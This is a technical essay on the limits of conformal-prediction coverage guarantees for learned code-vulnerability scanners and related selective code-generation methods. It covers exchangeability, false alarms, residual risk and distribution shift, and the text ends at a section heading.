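# Limits of coverage guarantees for learned code-vulnerability scanners

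## Learned scanners and what a coverage guarantee promises

A learned vulnerability scanner is a trained model that reads source code and estimates how likely it is to contain a security flaw. Some scanners are small classifiers trained on labelled functions, and others are large language models prompted to act as security auditors. The scanner gives each piece of code, typically one function, a suspicion score. A development team can use this score as a gate by choosing a threshold t. Code that scores below t passes, for instance into the main branch, while code that scores t or more is held until someone has reviewed it.

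When a neural network gives code a score of 0.9, finding out how often such code is vulnerable requires comparing the network's scores with the known status of other code. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that dates from the late 1990s, uses that comparison to derive a proved bound, such as "at most 5% of vulnerable functions will pass". Such a bound is called a coverage guarantee. It holds whatever the quality of the scanner, but only under assumptions about the code and the labels that are often doubtful for software.

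### What scanners read and return

Static analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep look for the same flaws by searching code, without running it, for matches to rules that people write. A typical rule describes text from a web form that reaches a database query unchecked. This pattern allows SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field. A developer can read the rule to see why it did or didn't match. A learned scanner has no such rules. Its weights respond to whatever separated vulnerable from safe examples in training, which may or may not be the flaw itself.

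In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) compared both kinds of tool on 26 small Python web applications deliberately filled with flaws for teaching and hacking contests. They hand-labeled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look dangerous. Semgrep found 17.5% of the vulnerabilities, and about one in five of its reports was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model with tools for reading and searching files, found 49.8%, and 78.5% of its reports were correct.

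The product Kolega.Dev ranked first, finding 80.9% of the vulnerabilities, with 38.8% of its reports correct. Pellew and Raza disclose that they work for the company that makes it. They also chose the main metric, which weights the share of vulnerabilities found nine times as heavily as the share of correct reports. With equal weights, Sonnet ranks first and Kolega.Dev drops to sixth. The labels, scanner outputs and scoring code are public, so anyone can redo the scoring, but the product's internals are proprietary. The gap between rule-based tools and most of the language models deserves more trust than Kolega.Dev's lead, though Pellew and Raza caution that the models had probably seen some of these public repositories in training.

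A coverage guarantee concerns the share of vulnerabilities that a scanner misses. In this benchmark, even Kolega.Dev missed 19%. A team that wants to miss only 5% has to make its scanner flag more, which requires a score threshold it can adjust. Pellew and Raza asked each general-purpose language model for a list of findings with a file, a line, a severity label and a weakness type from CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, but they did not ask for a score. A gate on such a list has a handful of settings at best, such as passing the code if the list is empty or if it holds nothing above medium severity. Calibrating such a scanner requires a graded number, which could be the probability that the model assigns to the answer "vulnerable" or the share of repeated runs that flag the function.

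### Deriving the guarantee

The threshold t comes from a calibration set of n vulnerable functions that played no part in training the scanner. The scanner scores each function, and t is the k-th smallest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down and α is the acceptable miss rate.

Suppose there are 499 vulnerable functions and α = 0.05. Then α(n + 1) is exactly 25, so t is the 25th-lowest score. How likely is a new vulnerable function to score below t and pass?

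Put its score in with the other 499 to make a list of 500. The new function passes only if fewer than 25 calibration scores are as low as its own or lower, which puts it among the 25 lowest of the 500. If nothing marks out the new function from the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 500. Its chance of being in the bottom 25 is therefore at most 25/500, or 5%. Write S for the score of the new function, and the general statement is

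P(S < t) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

When no two scores are equal, the first inequality becomes an equality. The bound still holds when there are ties, because the gate stops a function that scores exactly t.

The proof's one assumption is in the words "if nothing marks out the new function." Statisticians call it exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case in any way would leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy it, as do some sequences in which the draws depend on one another. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that draws without replacement from a finite pool satisfy it too. Under exchangeability, a function's position in the sequence carries no information about the function. If the calibration functions all come from old projects and the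 new one comes from a project started last week, position may carry a lot of information.

Exchangeable code gives exchangeable scores only if the scanner treats all 500 functions alike. A scanner trained on the calibration functions would probably give them higher suspicion scores than it gives to fresh vulnerable code. The 25th smallest score would then be too high, and more than 5% of new vulnerable functions would score below it. A team makes a subtler version of the same mistake if it trains two scanners, keeps whichever does better on the calibration set, and then computes the threshold from that same set. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers, as an exercise, to explain why this kind of choice voids the guarantee.

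Leaving safe code out of the calibration set, however, is legitimate. If the whole stream of functions is exchangeable, the vulnerable ones are also exchangeable among themselves, which is the basis of what the textbook calls label-conditional coverage. The 5% then applies only to vulnerable code.

The recipe also needs at least 19 vulnerable functions for a promise of 5%. With fewer, 0.05 × (n + 1) is less than 1, so k is zero and there is no k-th smallest score to use. The gate then has to stop everything. A promise of 1% needs at least 99 vulnerable functions, and a promise of 0.1% needs at least 999.

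### Why a poor scanner pays in false alarms

The argument for the guarantee does not depend on how good the scanner is. It uses only the rank of the new score among the old ones and a symmetry that holds for any fixed scoring rule. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the extreme case of scores that are pure random noise, where the guarantee still holds but the output is useless.

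A scanner can meet a coverage guarantee by flagging a lot of safe code. Random scores have the same distribution for vulnerable and safe functions, so a threshold that flags 95% of the vulnerable ones also flags about 95% of the safe ones. A perfect scanner scores every vulnerable function above every safe one. Its threshold is the score of some vulnerable function, so all the safe code falls below it and the false-alarm rate is zero. Both scanners have the same 5% guarantee, and they differ only in how much safe code reviewers have to read.

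Coarse scores can also increase the amount of code that needs review. Suppose a language model grades suspicion from 1 to 4 and gives the lowest grade to 30 of the 499 vulnerable calibration functions. The 25th smallest score is then 1. No function can score below 1, so none passes and all code must be reviewed before it is merged. The guarantee still holds because the miss rate is zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without ties the method overshoots its target by at most 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2 percentage points here. With ties, as in this example, the overshoot can be much larger.

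### What the 5% averages over

The 5% is an average taken partly over random draws of the calibration set. Another team that sampled its own 499 vulnerable functions from the same population would get a different threshold with a different true miss rate. The theorem bounds the mean miss rate across all such teams, not the miss rate of the threshold a particular team has installed.

For independent draws and scores without ties, the textbook gives the full distribution of the realised miss rate. In this example it is a Beta distribution with parameters 25 and 475. Its mean is 5% and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so the standard deviation is about 0.97 percentage points. A true miss rate of 4% or 6% is therefore quite ordinary, and a little under half of all teams end up above 5%.

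A team that wants a guarantee about its own threshold can use a more cautious version of the recipe, described by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which aims far enough below α to allow for chance variation in the calibration sample. With 499 functions, taking the 19th smallest score instead of the 25th keeps the true miss rate at or below 5% in about nine calibration draws out of ten. The lower threshold stops more safe code. The guarantee also requires independent draws, because if the calibration scores are only exchangeable, their distribution need not converge to the population's.

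The guarantee also averages over all vulnerable code. Suppose a codebase has 200 vulnerable functions, 160 with injection flaws and 40 with race conditions (errors that appear only when two operations overlap in time). A scanner that misses 2 of the injection flaws and 8 of the race conditions misses 5% of the vulnerable functions overall but 20% of the race conditions. Under the theorem, a scanner could even miss every instance of a flaw type that makes up 5% of vulnerable code and still have an overall miss rate of 5%.

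A team can fix some of this by calibrating a separate threshold for each group, provided it can identify the group in advance, as it can with programming language, and has at least 19 vulnerable examples from each. However, calibration cannot guarantee that a particular function has at most a 5% chance of being a missed vulnerability. The textbook shows that when inputs are so varied that no particular one has a positive probability of appearing, a method that guarantees coverage for each input separately can do essentially no better than a random answer that ignores the input.

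### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose 10,000 functions go through the gate and 200 are vulnerable. The scanner misses 5% of the vulnerable functions and raises false alarms on 30% of the safe ones. The table compares this scanner with one that assigns random scores and has the same miss rate.

| | Scanner with 30% false alarms | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions that pass | 10 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
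| Safe functions that pass | 6,860 of 9,800 | 490 of 9,800 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| Passed and vulnerable, as a share of all code | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Residual risk: vulnerable share of passed code | about 0.15% | 2% |

The guarantee applies to the miss rate, which is the 10 missed functions divided by the 200 vulnerable ones, or 5%. Dividing the same 10 by all 10,000 functions gives 0.1%. Dividing them by the 6,870 functions that passed gives the residual risk, about 0.15%, which is probably the number a manager has in mind when asking whether the functions that passed are safe to ship.

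Residual risk depends on the false-alarm rate and the initial share of vulnerable code, neither of which the guarantee constrains. The random scorer meets its 5% guarantee, yet 2% of the code it passes is vulnerable, the same proportion as among the 10,000 functions before scanning. The gate reduces the amount of code that passes without making that code any safer.

About 94% of the alarms that reviewers see from the better scanner are false, since it flags 2,940 safe functions and 190 vulnerable ones. Its false-alarm rate, the share of safe functions it flags, is only 30%, but safe functions are so much more common that they still produce most of the alarms. For the same reason, the shares of correct reports that Pellew and Raza measured on applications packed with flaws would probably be lower in ordinary code, where flaws are sparser.

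Other promises are possible. An extension called conformal risk control bounds the average of a chosen loss instead of the plain miss rate.

### Other things that people call coverage

In conformal prediction, "coverage" is the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the true one. The scanner stops a function if the set includes "vulnerable" and lets it through otherwise, so 95% coverage on vulnerable code means a 5% miss rate.

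"Coverage" has at least three other meanings in related fields. In research on classifiers that may decline to answer, it means the share of cases the classifier answers. A scanner that gave a verdict on 60% of functions and sent the rest to a person would have 60% coverage in that sense, whatever its error rate. Software testers use the word for the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests run. People who buy security tools often use it for the range of weakness types a tool checks for.

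Pellew and Raza use the word in this last way, and one of their results shows how much the range can matter. An open-source agent from GitHub Security Lab, which examines only three to five categories of threat in each repository, found fewer than 8% of the vulnerabilities, although about 60% of its reports were correct. Even a tool that checks for every type in the catalogue can miss most instances of each.

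### Mistakes in computing the rank

The usual numerical functions compute the wrong threshold. The proof uses the 25th smallest score, but these functions take a level such as 0.05 and interpolate between neighbouring scores. With 499 scores, the default setting of NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, converts 0.05 to position 25.9. The threshold then lies between the 25th and 26th scores, so the bound is 26/500, or 5.2%, rather than 5%.

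Lalakiya (2026), in *A level is not a rank*, audited 10 conformal-prediction packages and found 39 places where the code turns a level into a rank. All seven implementations for tabular data (sets of separate labelled cases), which is the kind of calibration a scanner would use, reached the required rank or slightly exceeded it, which is the safe direction. The problems were in forecasting packages. In one of them, darts, coverage fell short by 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points at some small calibration sizes but not at others, so a spot check at one size could have missed the problem.

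An error of one rank hardly matters at n = 499, where it moves the bound by 0.2 percentage points, compared with a spread of about one point between calibration draws. Very small calibration sets are more dangerous because there may be no rank that supports the requested level. In that situation, 5 of the 14 public call paths that Lalakiya ran returned an ordinary finite number with no warning. For example, if a team calibrates on eight examples of a rare weakness and its software silently uses the lowest score as the threshold, the bound is 1/9, about 11%, but the report may still show 5%. The audit is one person's preprint on packages chosen by name, so its counts describe only those packages.

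### The guarantee as an argument

With the rank right, the 5% still rests on premises that no calculation on the calibration scores can establish. Written out, the argument runs:

1. New code resembles the calibration code. In the terms of the proof, a new vulnerable function is exchangeable with the n functions that set the threshold.
2. Nobody chose the code to lower its score. Strictly this is part of exchangeability, since code that someone has tuned against the scanner is not exchangeable with code that nobody has tuned. It gets its own line because an attacker can react to the gate, while ordinary change in a codebase does not aim at anything.
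3. The calibration labels are right. If some of the n functions are in fact harmless, the ranks describe a mixture of vulnerable and harmless code, and so does the 5%.
4. The labels cover the errors that matter. A threshold computed from memory errors bounds the miss rate for memory errors. It gives no bound for a payment function that charges the wrong customer.

Therefore, the gate will pass at most 5% of the functions it should stop, averaged over calibration draws and over all code with such errors.

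## Guarantees built so far for code

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a conformal guarantee for a learned vulnerability scanner. The evidence on how one would behave comes from similar systems, including alarms in other fields that work exactly like a scanner gate and code generators that withhold all or part of a program when the model has probably got it wrong.

Guarantees for alarms in other fields suggest that mathematics is not what is missing for code. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) sets the threshold of a camera-based alarm to control its miss rate. Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, calibrated a screen for companies that make DNA to order and must catch requests for hazardous sequences. The usual screen compares each order with a list of known hazards. When the hazardous sequence came from a taxonomic family with no member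 on the list, this comparison hardly separated dangerous orders from harmless ones. Meeting the certified miss rate then meant flagging 100% of the harmless orders, the same result as for the random scorer in the previous section, but on a realistic task. Hasan's own screen combines three signals: similarity to known toxins, the pooled scores of five language models, and closeness to clusters in an embedding (a numerical map that places similar descriptions near each other).

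### The rule behind most of these systems

Both alarms use conformal risk control, which statisticians introduced in 2022. It extends the rank rule of the previous section from a yes-or-no error to any loss with a known maximum, B. The loss must never rise as the gate gets stricter, and the n calibration cases must be exchangeable with the new one. The team then chooses the least strict setting at which

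(n/(n + 1)) × average calibration loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

To see why, suppose the team already knew the new case's loss at every setting. It could average the loss over all n + 1 cases and choose the least strict setting at which that average is at most α. This choice treats all n + 1 cases alike, so the new case's expected loss is the same as any other case's, and therefore at most α. In practice the team doesn't know the new case's loss, so the rule uses the worst possible value, B, instead. This can only keep the setting the same or make it stricter, and a stricter setting never increases the loss.

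For a scanner gate, the loss is 1 if a vulnerable function passes and 0 if the gate stops it, so B = 1. The rule becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 499 vulnerable functions and α = 0.05, the gate may miss 24 of them, which puts the threshold at the 25th-lowest score, as before.

The extension is useful when some misses are worse than others. A team could assign a penalty of 10 for missing a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server and 1 for missing a minor information leak. α is then an average penalty per vulnerable function instead of a probability.

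However, the average loss cannot be negative, so neither the left side of the rule nor α can be lower than B/(n + 1). With 499 functions, the lowest possible α is 1/500, or 0.002, for a yes-or-no loss and 10/500, or 0.02, with the tenfold penalty. If a few errors carry very high penalties, reaching the same α therefore requires a much larger calibration set, even if none of those errors occur in it.

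The unit that n counts also matters. If 500 vulnerable functions come from 20 repositories, and functions from the same repository resemble each other, they are probably not exchangeable with a function from a new repository. The repositories themselves might be exchangeable, so the team could define the loss as the share of a repository's vulnerable functions that pass. However, n would then be 20, and the lowest possible α would be 1/21, or about 4.8%.

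### joint-CRC: tests and static analysis together

The most similar method that deals with code security is joint-CRC, from *Selective Code Generation under Correctness and Security Risk*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. It determines whether to hand over a program that a language model has just generated, and does not scan code that people have already written.

For each problem, the model writes eight candidate programs. The system runs a set of tests and a static analyser on all of them and groups the candidates by their combined results. A group is good if its programs pass the tests and the analyser finds nothing in them. The score is the size of the largest good group. With a calibrated threshold of four, the system accepts if that group has five programs and returns nothing if it has only two. Unlike a scanner's suspicion score, a high score here is a reason for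 trust.

Conformal risk control sets the threshold to bound the risk of a "joint silent failure", in which the system accepts a program that fails a test, triggers the analyser, or both.

The experiment used thirteen prompts for single functions, each tied to a CWE weakness type, and two code generators. joint-CRC accepted correct and clean code in 82.6% of cases, with a reported spread of 1.4 points, and made no joint silent failures. Three simpler approaches did much worse:

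| Approach | Bad code that gets through |
|---|---|
| Take the model's first program | 42% |
| Take the first program if Semgrep finds nothing | 26% |
| Conformal risk control on the security result alone | 34% |

The security-only version had no security failures, so the 34% of bad programs it accepted must all have failed the tests. Its guarantee covered only security and held, but the developer still got a program that didn't work about a third of the time.

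### What thirteen prompts can support

Thirteen prompts are too few to support a guarantee at α = 5%, however they are divided between calibration and testing. If all thirteen are used for calibration, the lowest possible α is 1/14, about 7.1%, and none remain for testing. Calibrating on twelve and testing on one raises the minimum to 7.7%, and calibrating on seven and testing on six raises it to 12.5%.

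The prompt is the unit that has to be exchangeable, because the next user arrives with a new prompt. The 208 candidate programs (13 prompts, with eight candidates from each of two generators) should not be counted as the units, even though n = 208 would lower the minimum to about 0.5%. Eight answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If a prompt leads the model to build a database query from raw text, most of the drafts will do so.

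The abstract reports a figure of 82.6% of "cases", which cannot simply be prompts, because ten of the thirteen prompts would be 76.9% and eleven would be 84.6%. Pairing each prompt with each generator gives 26 cases, but 82.6% of 26 is not a whole number either. The figure is presumably an average over repeated runs or repeated splits of the same material. Repetition gives a steadier estimate for these thirteen prompts but provides almost no evidence about any other prompt.

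The absence of failures is weak evidence for the same reason. If the true failure rate were 20%, thirteen independent prompts would still produce no failures about one time in eighteen.

The zero by itself also shows little about whether the accepted code was safe. If the same tests and analyser both sort the candidates and judge the accepted program, a program from a good group cannot count as bad, whatever the threshold. *Selective Code Generation under Correctness and Security Risk* comes close to conceding this. It claims control only of the event as the tests and analyser define it, and leaves for future work the separate tests that would reveal hidden errors. The comparison with the baselines still holds, because it shows what happens when people check only correctness or only security.

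"Clean" also means only that one analyser raised no alert. Analysers often disagree. According to *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on finding insecure statements in generated code, a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. A program without an authorisation check could pass both the tests and the analyser and count as a success.

### Wrong answers among all tasks and among accepted ones

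joint-CRC bounds the share of all problems on which the system accepts a bad program. A bound of this kind is easy to meet when bad code is rare. If only 2% of programs were bad, a system that accepted everything would satisfy a promise of 5%. On the joint-CRC prompts 42% of the first programs were bad, so there the promise had some work to do.

A developer who has just received a program usually cares less about residual risk than about the share of accepted programs that are bad. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) makes this distinction for a system that sorts security alerts by the attacker's technique. Its theorem bounds the probability that the system acts on an alert and names the wrong technique, but the paper notes that this does not directly bound the error rate among the alerts the system acts on. The two rates can differ widely. If a code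 generator accepts programs for 10% of tasks, and accepts a wrong program for 5% of all tasks, half of its accepted programs are wrong.

Selective code generation with fuzzing aims to limit the error rate among accepted answers. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The method fuzzes a reference program that solves the task and turns the results into unit tests for the model's program. This avoids relying on handwritten tests, which are so few and hard to extend that a wrong program may pass them by luck. The generator then learns to abstain when its confidence is too low.

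The basic form of conformal risk control does not fit the error rate among accepted answers, because that rate can rise as the acceptance threshold gets stricter. If a generator accepts 20 programs and one is wrong, the error rate is 5%. A stricter threshold might reject ten correct programs and keep the wrong one, which would raise the rate to 10%.

One way around this is to fix a threshold in advance and count the errors among the calibration answers it accepts. If the tasks are independent, 59 accepted answers with no errors are enough to say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 5%. Only accepted answers count toward the 59, so a generator that accepts one task in ten would need about 590 calibration tasks. Choosing the best of several thresholds would require an additional correction.

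The reference program is the weak point for security because, if it lacks a check it needs, code with the same omission will pass the tests derived from its behaviour.

### Programs with holes in them

So far the choice has been between accepting a program and withholding it. In *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023) instead keep the parts that the model is sure of and replace the rest with holes. The resulting partial program represents every complete program made by filling the holes, and the guarantee is that the correct program is probably among them.

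In one example, a database query had to join three tables, but the model joined only two. The algorithm replaced the second table's name and the join condition with holes, and a user can restore the missing join by filling the second hole with a longer expression. The algorithm cuts only along the branches of the abstract syntax tree, the structure a compiler uses to represent a program, so it never leaves an unmatched bracket. It also limits the number of holes, and a single hole worked well in the experiments.

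PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the guarantee has two layers:

P(at least 1 − ε of new tasks have their right program in the set) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over draws of the calibration set. This is the same type of guarantee as the cautious threshold in the previous section, and the method is similar. Khakhar and colleagues compute a maximum number of calibration errors from n, ε and δ, then take the smallest sets that stay within it. In the scanner example the maximum is 18 misses out of 499, where the plain rule allows 24.

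To apply this, they needed a single parameter that runs from fewer holes to more. For each task, their algorithm therefore builds a sequence of partial programs, each of which keeps the previous program's cuts and adds more. Calibration determines how far along the sequence to go.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) object to two features of this design. Each partial program in the chain must contain or be contained in the others, which excludes partial programs that might have kept more of the code. The 2023 method also accepts only one program as correct, though several quite different programs may do the same job.

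Their replacement, RisCoSet, drops both restrictions. For every calibration task, it samples 20 additional programs from the model, runs the tests, and treats every program that passes as a correct answer. It then tries a range of settings. At each setting, it removes as few syntax tree nodes as possible while keeping the total uncertainty of the remaining nodes under a limit. A setting fails on a task if none of the correct answers fits the resulting partial program.

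RisCoSet treats the choice of setting as a series of statistical tests. Each test starts from the assumption that the setting's true failure rate is above α. With n calibration tasks, its p-value is

p = e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ number of observed failures),

where Bin(n, α) is the number of failures one would get from n independent tasks that each fail with probability α, and e is about 2.72. A small p means that a setting worse than α would rarely look so good. Among the settings that survive, after a correction for having tried several, RisCoSet uses the one that removes the least code. If none survives, it abstains.

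This approach also has a minimum α, which is higher than conformal risk control's. Xu and colleagues set δ at 0.1 and calibrated on half of each dataset, which is 82 tasks for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Even with no failures among those tasks, p only falls to 0.1 when α is about 3.9%. Conformal risk control could go down to 1/83, or 1.2%, because its guarantee is weaker. With thirteen calibration tasks, RisCoSet could not certify any α below 22%.

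The experiments covered three open-weight models and three sets of Python problems, with 100 random splits of each set. On average, the share of tasks whose partial program could be completed correctly stayed above 1 − α. This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it, because the theorem concerns how many individual splits fall short, which an average doesn't show. At α = 0.15, RisCoSet removed 24.5% fewer nodes than the best competing method on MBPP, a set of nearly 500 short problems, and 20.3% fewer on APPS.

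These methods can meet their guarantee trivially by leaving almost no code, just as a scanner can by flagging everything, because a program that consists of one large hole has room for every answer. One of the experiments on MBPP shows how close they can come to this. To save computing time, Xu and colleagues skipped the tests for programs in which the model seemed confident and labelled them correct. If at most a share ε of the labels is wrong as a result (this ε is unrelated to the one in the PAC formula), the bound on the failure rate loosens from α to α + ε(1 − α).

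| Permitted label errors | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Nodes removed | Programs left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 88.5% | 71.8% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 50.6% | 29.4% |
| 20% | 72.0% | 74.1% | 27.8% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 63.0% | 66.5% | 3.4% | 84.4% |

The guarantee in the first row is strong, but it applies to a program with almost three quarters of its tree missing. In the last row, the program is nearly whole, but it may have no correct completion more than a third of the time.

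Neither method uses security labels. Khakhar and colleagues compare the result with a reference program, and Xu and colleagues check it with tests, so a partial program can satisfy either guarantee and still contain a vulnerability.

The table below compares the systems for code with the scanner gate from the previous section, a procedure that has not yet been implemented. The two partial-program methods require tasks to be independent, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

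| System | Score | Label source | Bounded event | Unit of exchangeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner gate (hypothetical) | Suspicion score of a function | Patch record, analyser, test, proof or person | A vulnerable function passes, as a share of vulnerable functions | Vulnerable function |
| joint-CRC | Size of the largest group of candidates that pass both checks | Supplied tests and a static analyser | The system accepts a program that fails either check, as a share of all problems | Prompt |
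| Selective generation with fuzzing | Model's confidence in its program | Tests generated from a reference program | A program is wrong, as a share of accepted programs | Programming task |
| Partial programs of Khakhar and colleagues | Model's probabilities for the parts of a program | One reference program | The reference program does not fit the partial program | Programming task, drawn independently |
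| RisCoSet of Xu and colleagues | Model's probabilities for the nodes of the syntax tree | Tests run on sampled programs | No right answer fits the partial program | Programming task, drawn independently |

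## Why a change in the code breaks the guarantee

Each of these guarantees, including the scanner gate's, assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. This is rarely exactly true, because software keeps changing. Vulnerable code can become more or less common, the kinds of vulnerable code can change, and unmodified code can become vulnerable when something around it changes. These changes have quite different effects on a promised miss rate of 5%.

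### When vulnerable code becomes more common

Suppose 2% of the functions in a team's usual code are vulnerable, and the team now runs its scanner on a neglected system where 40% are. If the vulnerable functions look like the old vulnerable ones, and the safe functions like the old safe ones, the miss rate stays the same. The threshold was set using only vulnerable functions, so it does not depend on how common they are. Statisticians call this change label shift, and Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a guarantee given separately for each label holds however large the shift is.

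Residual risk has no such protection. If π is the vulnerable share of all code, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

residual risk = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

With m at 5% and f at 30%, the results are:

| Vulnerable share of all code | Miss rate | Residual risk | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | about 0.15% | 6% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.8% | 26% |
| 40% | 5% | 4.5% | 68% |

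The guarantee holds in every row, but code that passed the gate is about 30 times as likely to be vulnerable in the bottom row as in the top row. Reviewers might think the scanner had improved, because far more of its alarms are now correct.

This change can also break a bound on errors as a share of all cases, such as joint-CRC's. In the example, functions that are vulnerable and pass the scanner rise from 0.1% to 2% of all code.

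### When the vulnerable code is different

A company that used to build web pages may start writing payment software, or move from Java to Go. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the chance that any particular function is vulnerable stays the same. The scanner's miss rate can still change. After a move to payment software, for example, most of the vulnerable functions come from payment code, and the scanner may be worse at recognising flaws there.

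An attacker who rewrites code to lower its score causes a shift of the same kind, and probably a much worse one.

### When only the surroundings change

Suppose a C function copies a user name into a 64-byte buffer without checking the name's length. This is harmless as long as its only caller passes names of at most 20 characters. If a developer then connects the function to a web form that accepts names of any length, an attacker can write past the end of the buffer. The function's text has not changed, so a scanner that analyzes one function at a time gives it the same score.

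Functions like this become vulnerable but keep the scores they had as safe code. Suppose they now make up 10% of vulnerable functions, had been absent from the calibration set, and pass the scanner as often as safe code does, 70% of the time. The miss rate then rises from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 70%, or 11.5%. Conversely, adding a length check to the caller can turn a correct alarm into a false one.

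A scanner that also reads the callers may be able to track such changes, because its input changes when the callers do. The calibration set may also already contain some flaws of this kind, in which case the miss rate changes only if their share changes.

### A bound on the damage

The loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), between the distribution P of the old vulnerable code and the distribution Q of the new. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

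*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on predictors whose use changes the data they later meet, has a short proof that carries over directly to the scanner gate:

1. On old vulnerable code, the usual rank argument gives a miss rate of at most α, averaged over calibration draws.
2. For any fixed threshold t, "the function scores below t" is a single event. Its probability under Q therefore exceeds its probability under P by at most TV(P, Q). This is true of every threshold, so it is true of whichever one the calibration set produces.
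3. Averaging over calibration draws gives

miss rate on new code ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

The proof needs the new function to be independent of the calibration set, but it makes no assumption about how the code has changed.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) derives bounds of this type but calls their practical value in conformal prediction debatable, because the distance between the calibration and test distributions doesn't shrink as the calibration set grows. A change in the code can therefore reduce coverage as much for a team with 50,000 old vulnerable functions as for a team with 499. More old data only makes the threshold more precise for old code.

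### Only the scores matter

The bound can also be far higher than the actual miss rate. Suppose a company reformats its whole codebase from tabs to spaces. No new function is identical to an old one, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound allows a miss rate of 100%. But if the scanner discards whitespace before it scores the code, the scores and the miss rate don't change.

Step 2 of the proof uses only events of the form "the score is below t", so it is enough to consider the largest gap, over all thresholds t, between the shares of old and new vulnerable functions that score below t. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the two score distributions. It never exceeds the total variation distance, and variants of it appear in the sharper bounds that Paul and Kuchibhotla prove. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution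 Shift* (2026) is more specific and writes the coverage loss as the gap at the one threshold in use. For example, if a shift moves scores from 0.9 to 0.7 and the threshold is 0.3, no coverage is lost because the scores stay above the threshold.

Large score shifts occur in practice. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of predictors during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports KS distances of 0.68 to 0.96 on the tasks where coverage collapsed. The link between large distances and collapse is partly mathematical, since coverage cannot fall by 60 points unless the distance is at least 0.6. The study does not concern code, and the next section presents evidence on how far scanners' scores move.

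Measuring the distance for a new codebase requires many labelled vulnerable functions from that codebase. *Lecture 13* (2024), from a University of Pennsylvania course on trustworthy machine learning, gives the standard inequality, which states that with probability 1 − δ, the observed distribution of n independent scores lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one at every point. With 100 labelled functions and 90% confidence, the margin is 12 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 15,000 functions, and a team with that many could recalibrate on them instead of measuring the distance.

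### One unfamiliar weakness type

Suppose that a scanner misses 5% of vulnerabilities like those in its calibration set, but 20% of new vulnerabilities belong to a type that was absent from the set, and the scanner misses 90% of these. Out of 1,000 new vulnerable functions, it misses 40 of the 800 familiar ones and 180 of the 200 unfamiliar ones, so its overall miss rate is 22%.

The two populations differ in a fifth of their members, so the total variation distance is at most 0.2 and the bound is 25%. The actual figure comes close, and would reach 25% if the scanner missed every flaw of the new type and that type had replaced only flaws the scanner used to catch.

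The miss rate here is 5% plus 0.85 times the new type's share of vulnerabilities, so even a 6% share doubles it. If the miss rate reaches 22% and the vulnerable share of all code also rises from 2% to 40%, the residual risk is about 17%.

The guarantee can also break when the mix of existing vulnerability types changes, even if the change makes the code safer. In the earlier example, the scanner missed 2 of 160 injection flaws and 8 of 40 race conditions, and the overall miss rate of 5% depended on how common each type was in that codebase. Now the team adopts a database library that makes injection impossible. The next batch has only 40 race conditions, and the scanner again misses 8. The miss rate is now 20%, four times what the team promised, although the team ships 8 vulnerable functions instead of 10.

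### A separate threshold for each type

The direct fix is to calibrate the scanner separately for each weakness type, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. The bound then holds for injection flaws and for race conditions, so it also holds for any mixture of the two.

Weakness type is harder to group by than programming language, because nobody knows before review whether a new function has a flaw, or what type it is. The gate therefore has to stop a function if its score reaches the threshold for any type. With a single suspicion score, this means the lowest threshold applies to every function. If the threshold is 0.1 for race conditions and 0.6 for injection flaws, the gate has to stop all code that scores 0.1 or more.

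A scanner that gives a separate score for each type avoids this, but its false alarms add up. Ten thresholds that each flag 5% of safe functions could together flag as many as half.

Rare vulnerability types are also a problem, because at α = 0.05 each type needs at least 19 examples of its own. With only 18 race conditions, no threshold can support the guarantee for that type, and the gate would have to block all code because any function might contain one. The team can exclude the type from the guarantee or pool it with similar types. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention a published method that clusters classes this way, but the guarantee then holds only on average across the cluster.

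A threshold based on only 19 examples can also be unreliable. It is the lowest of the 19 scores, and if the examples are drawn independently and no scores tie, the true miss rate exceeds 10% in about 13.5% of calibration sets. Calibrating separately for each vulnerability type does not help if the code changes within a type, for instance if the race conditions in a new Go service look nothing like the old ones in Java.

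### Why no useful guarantee covers every function

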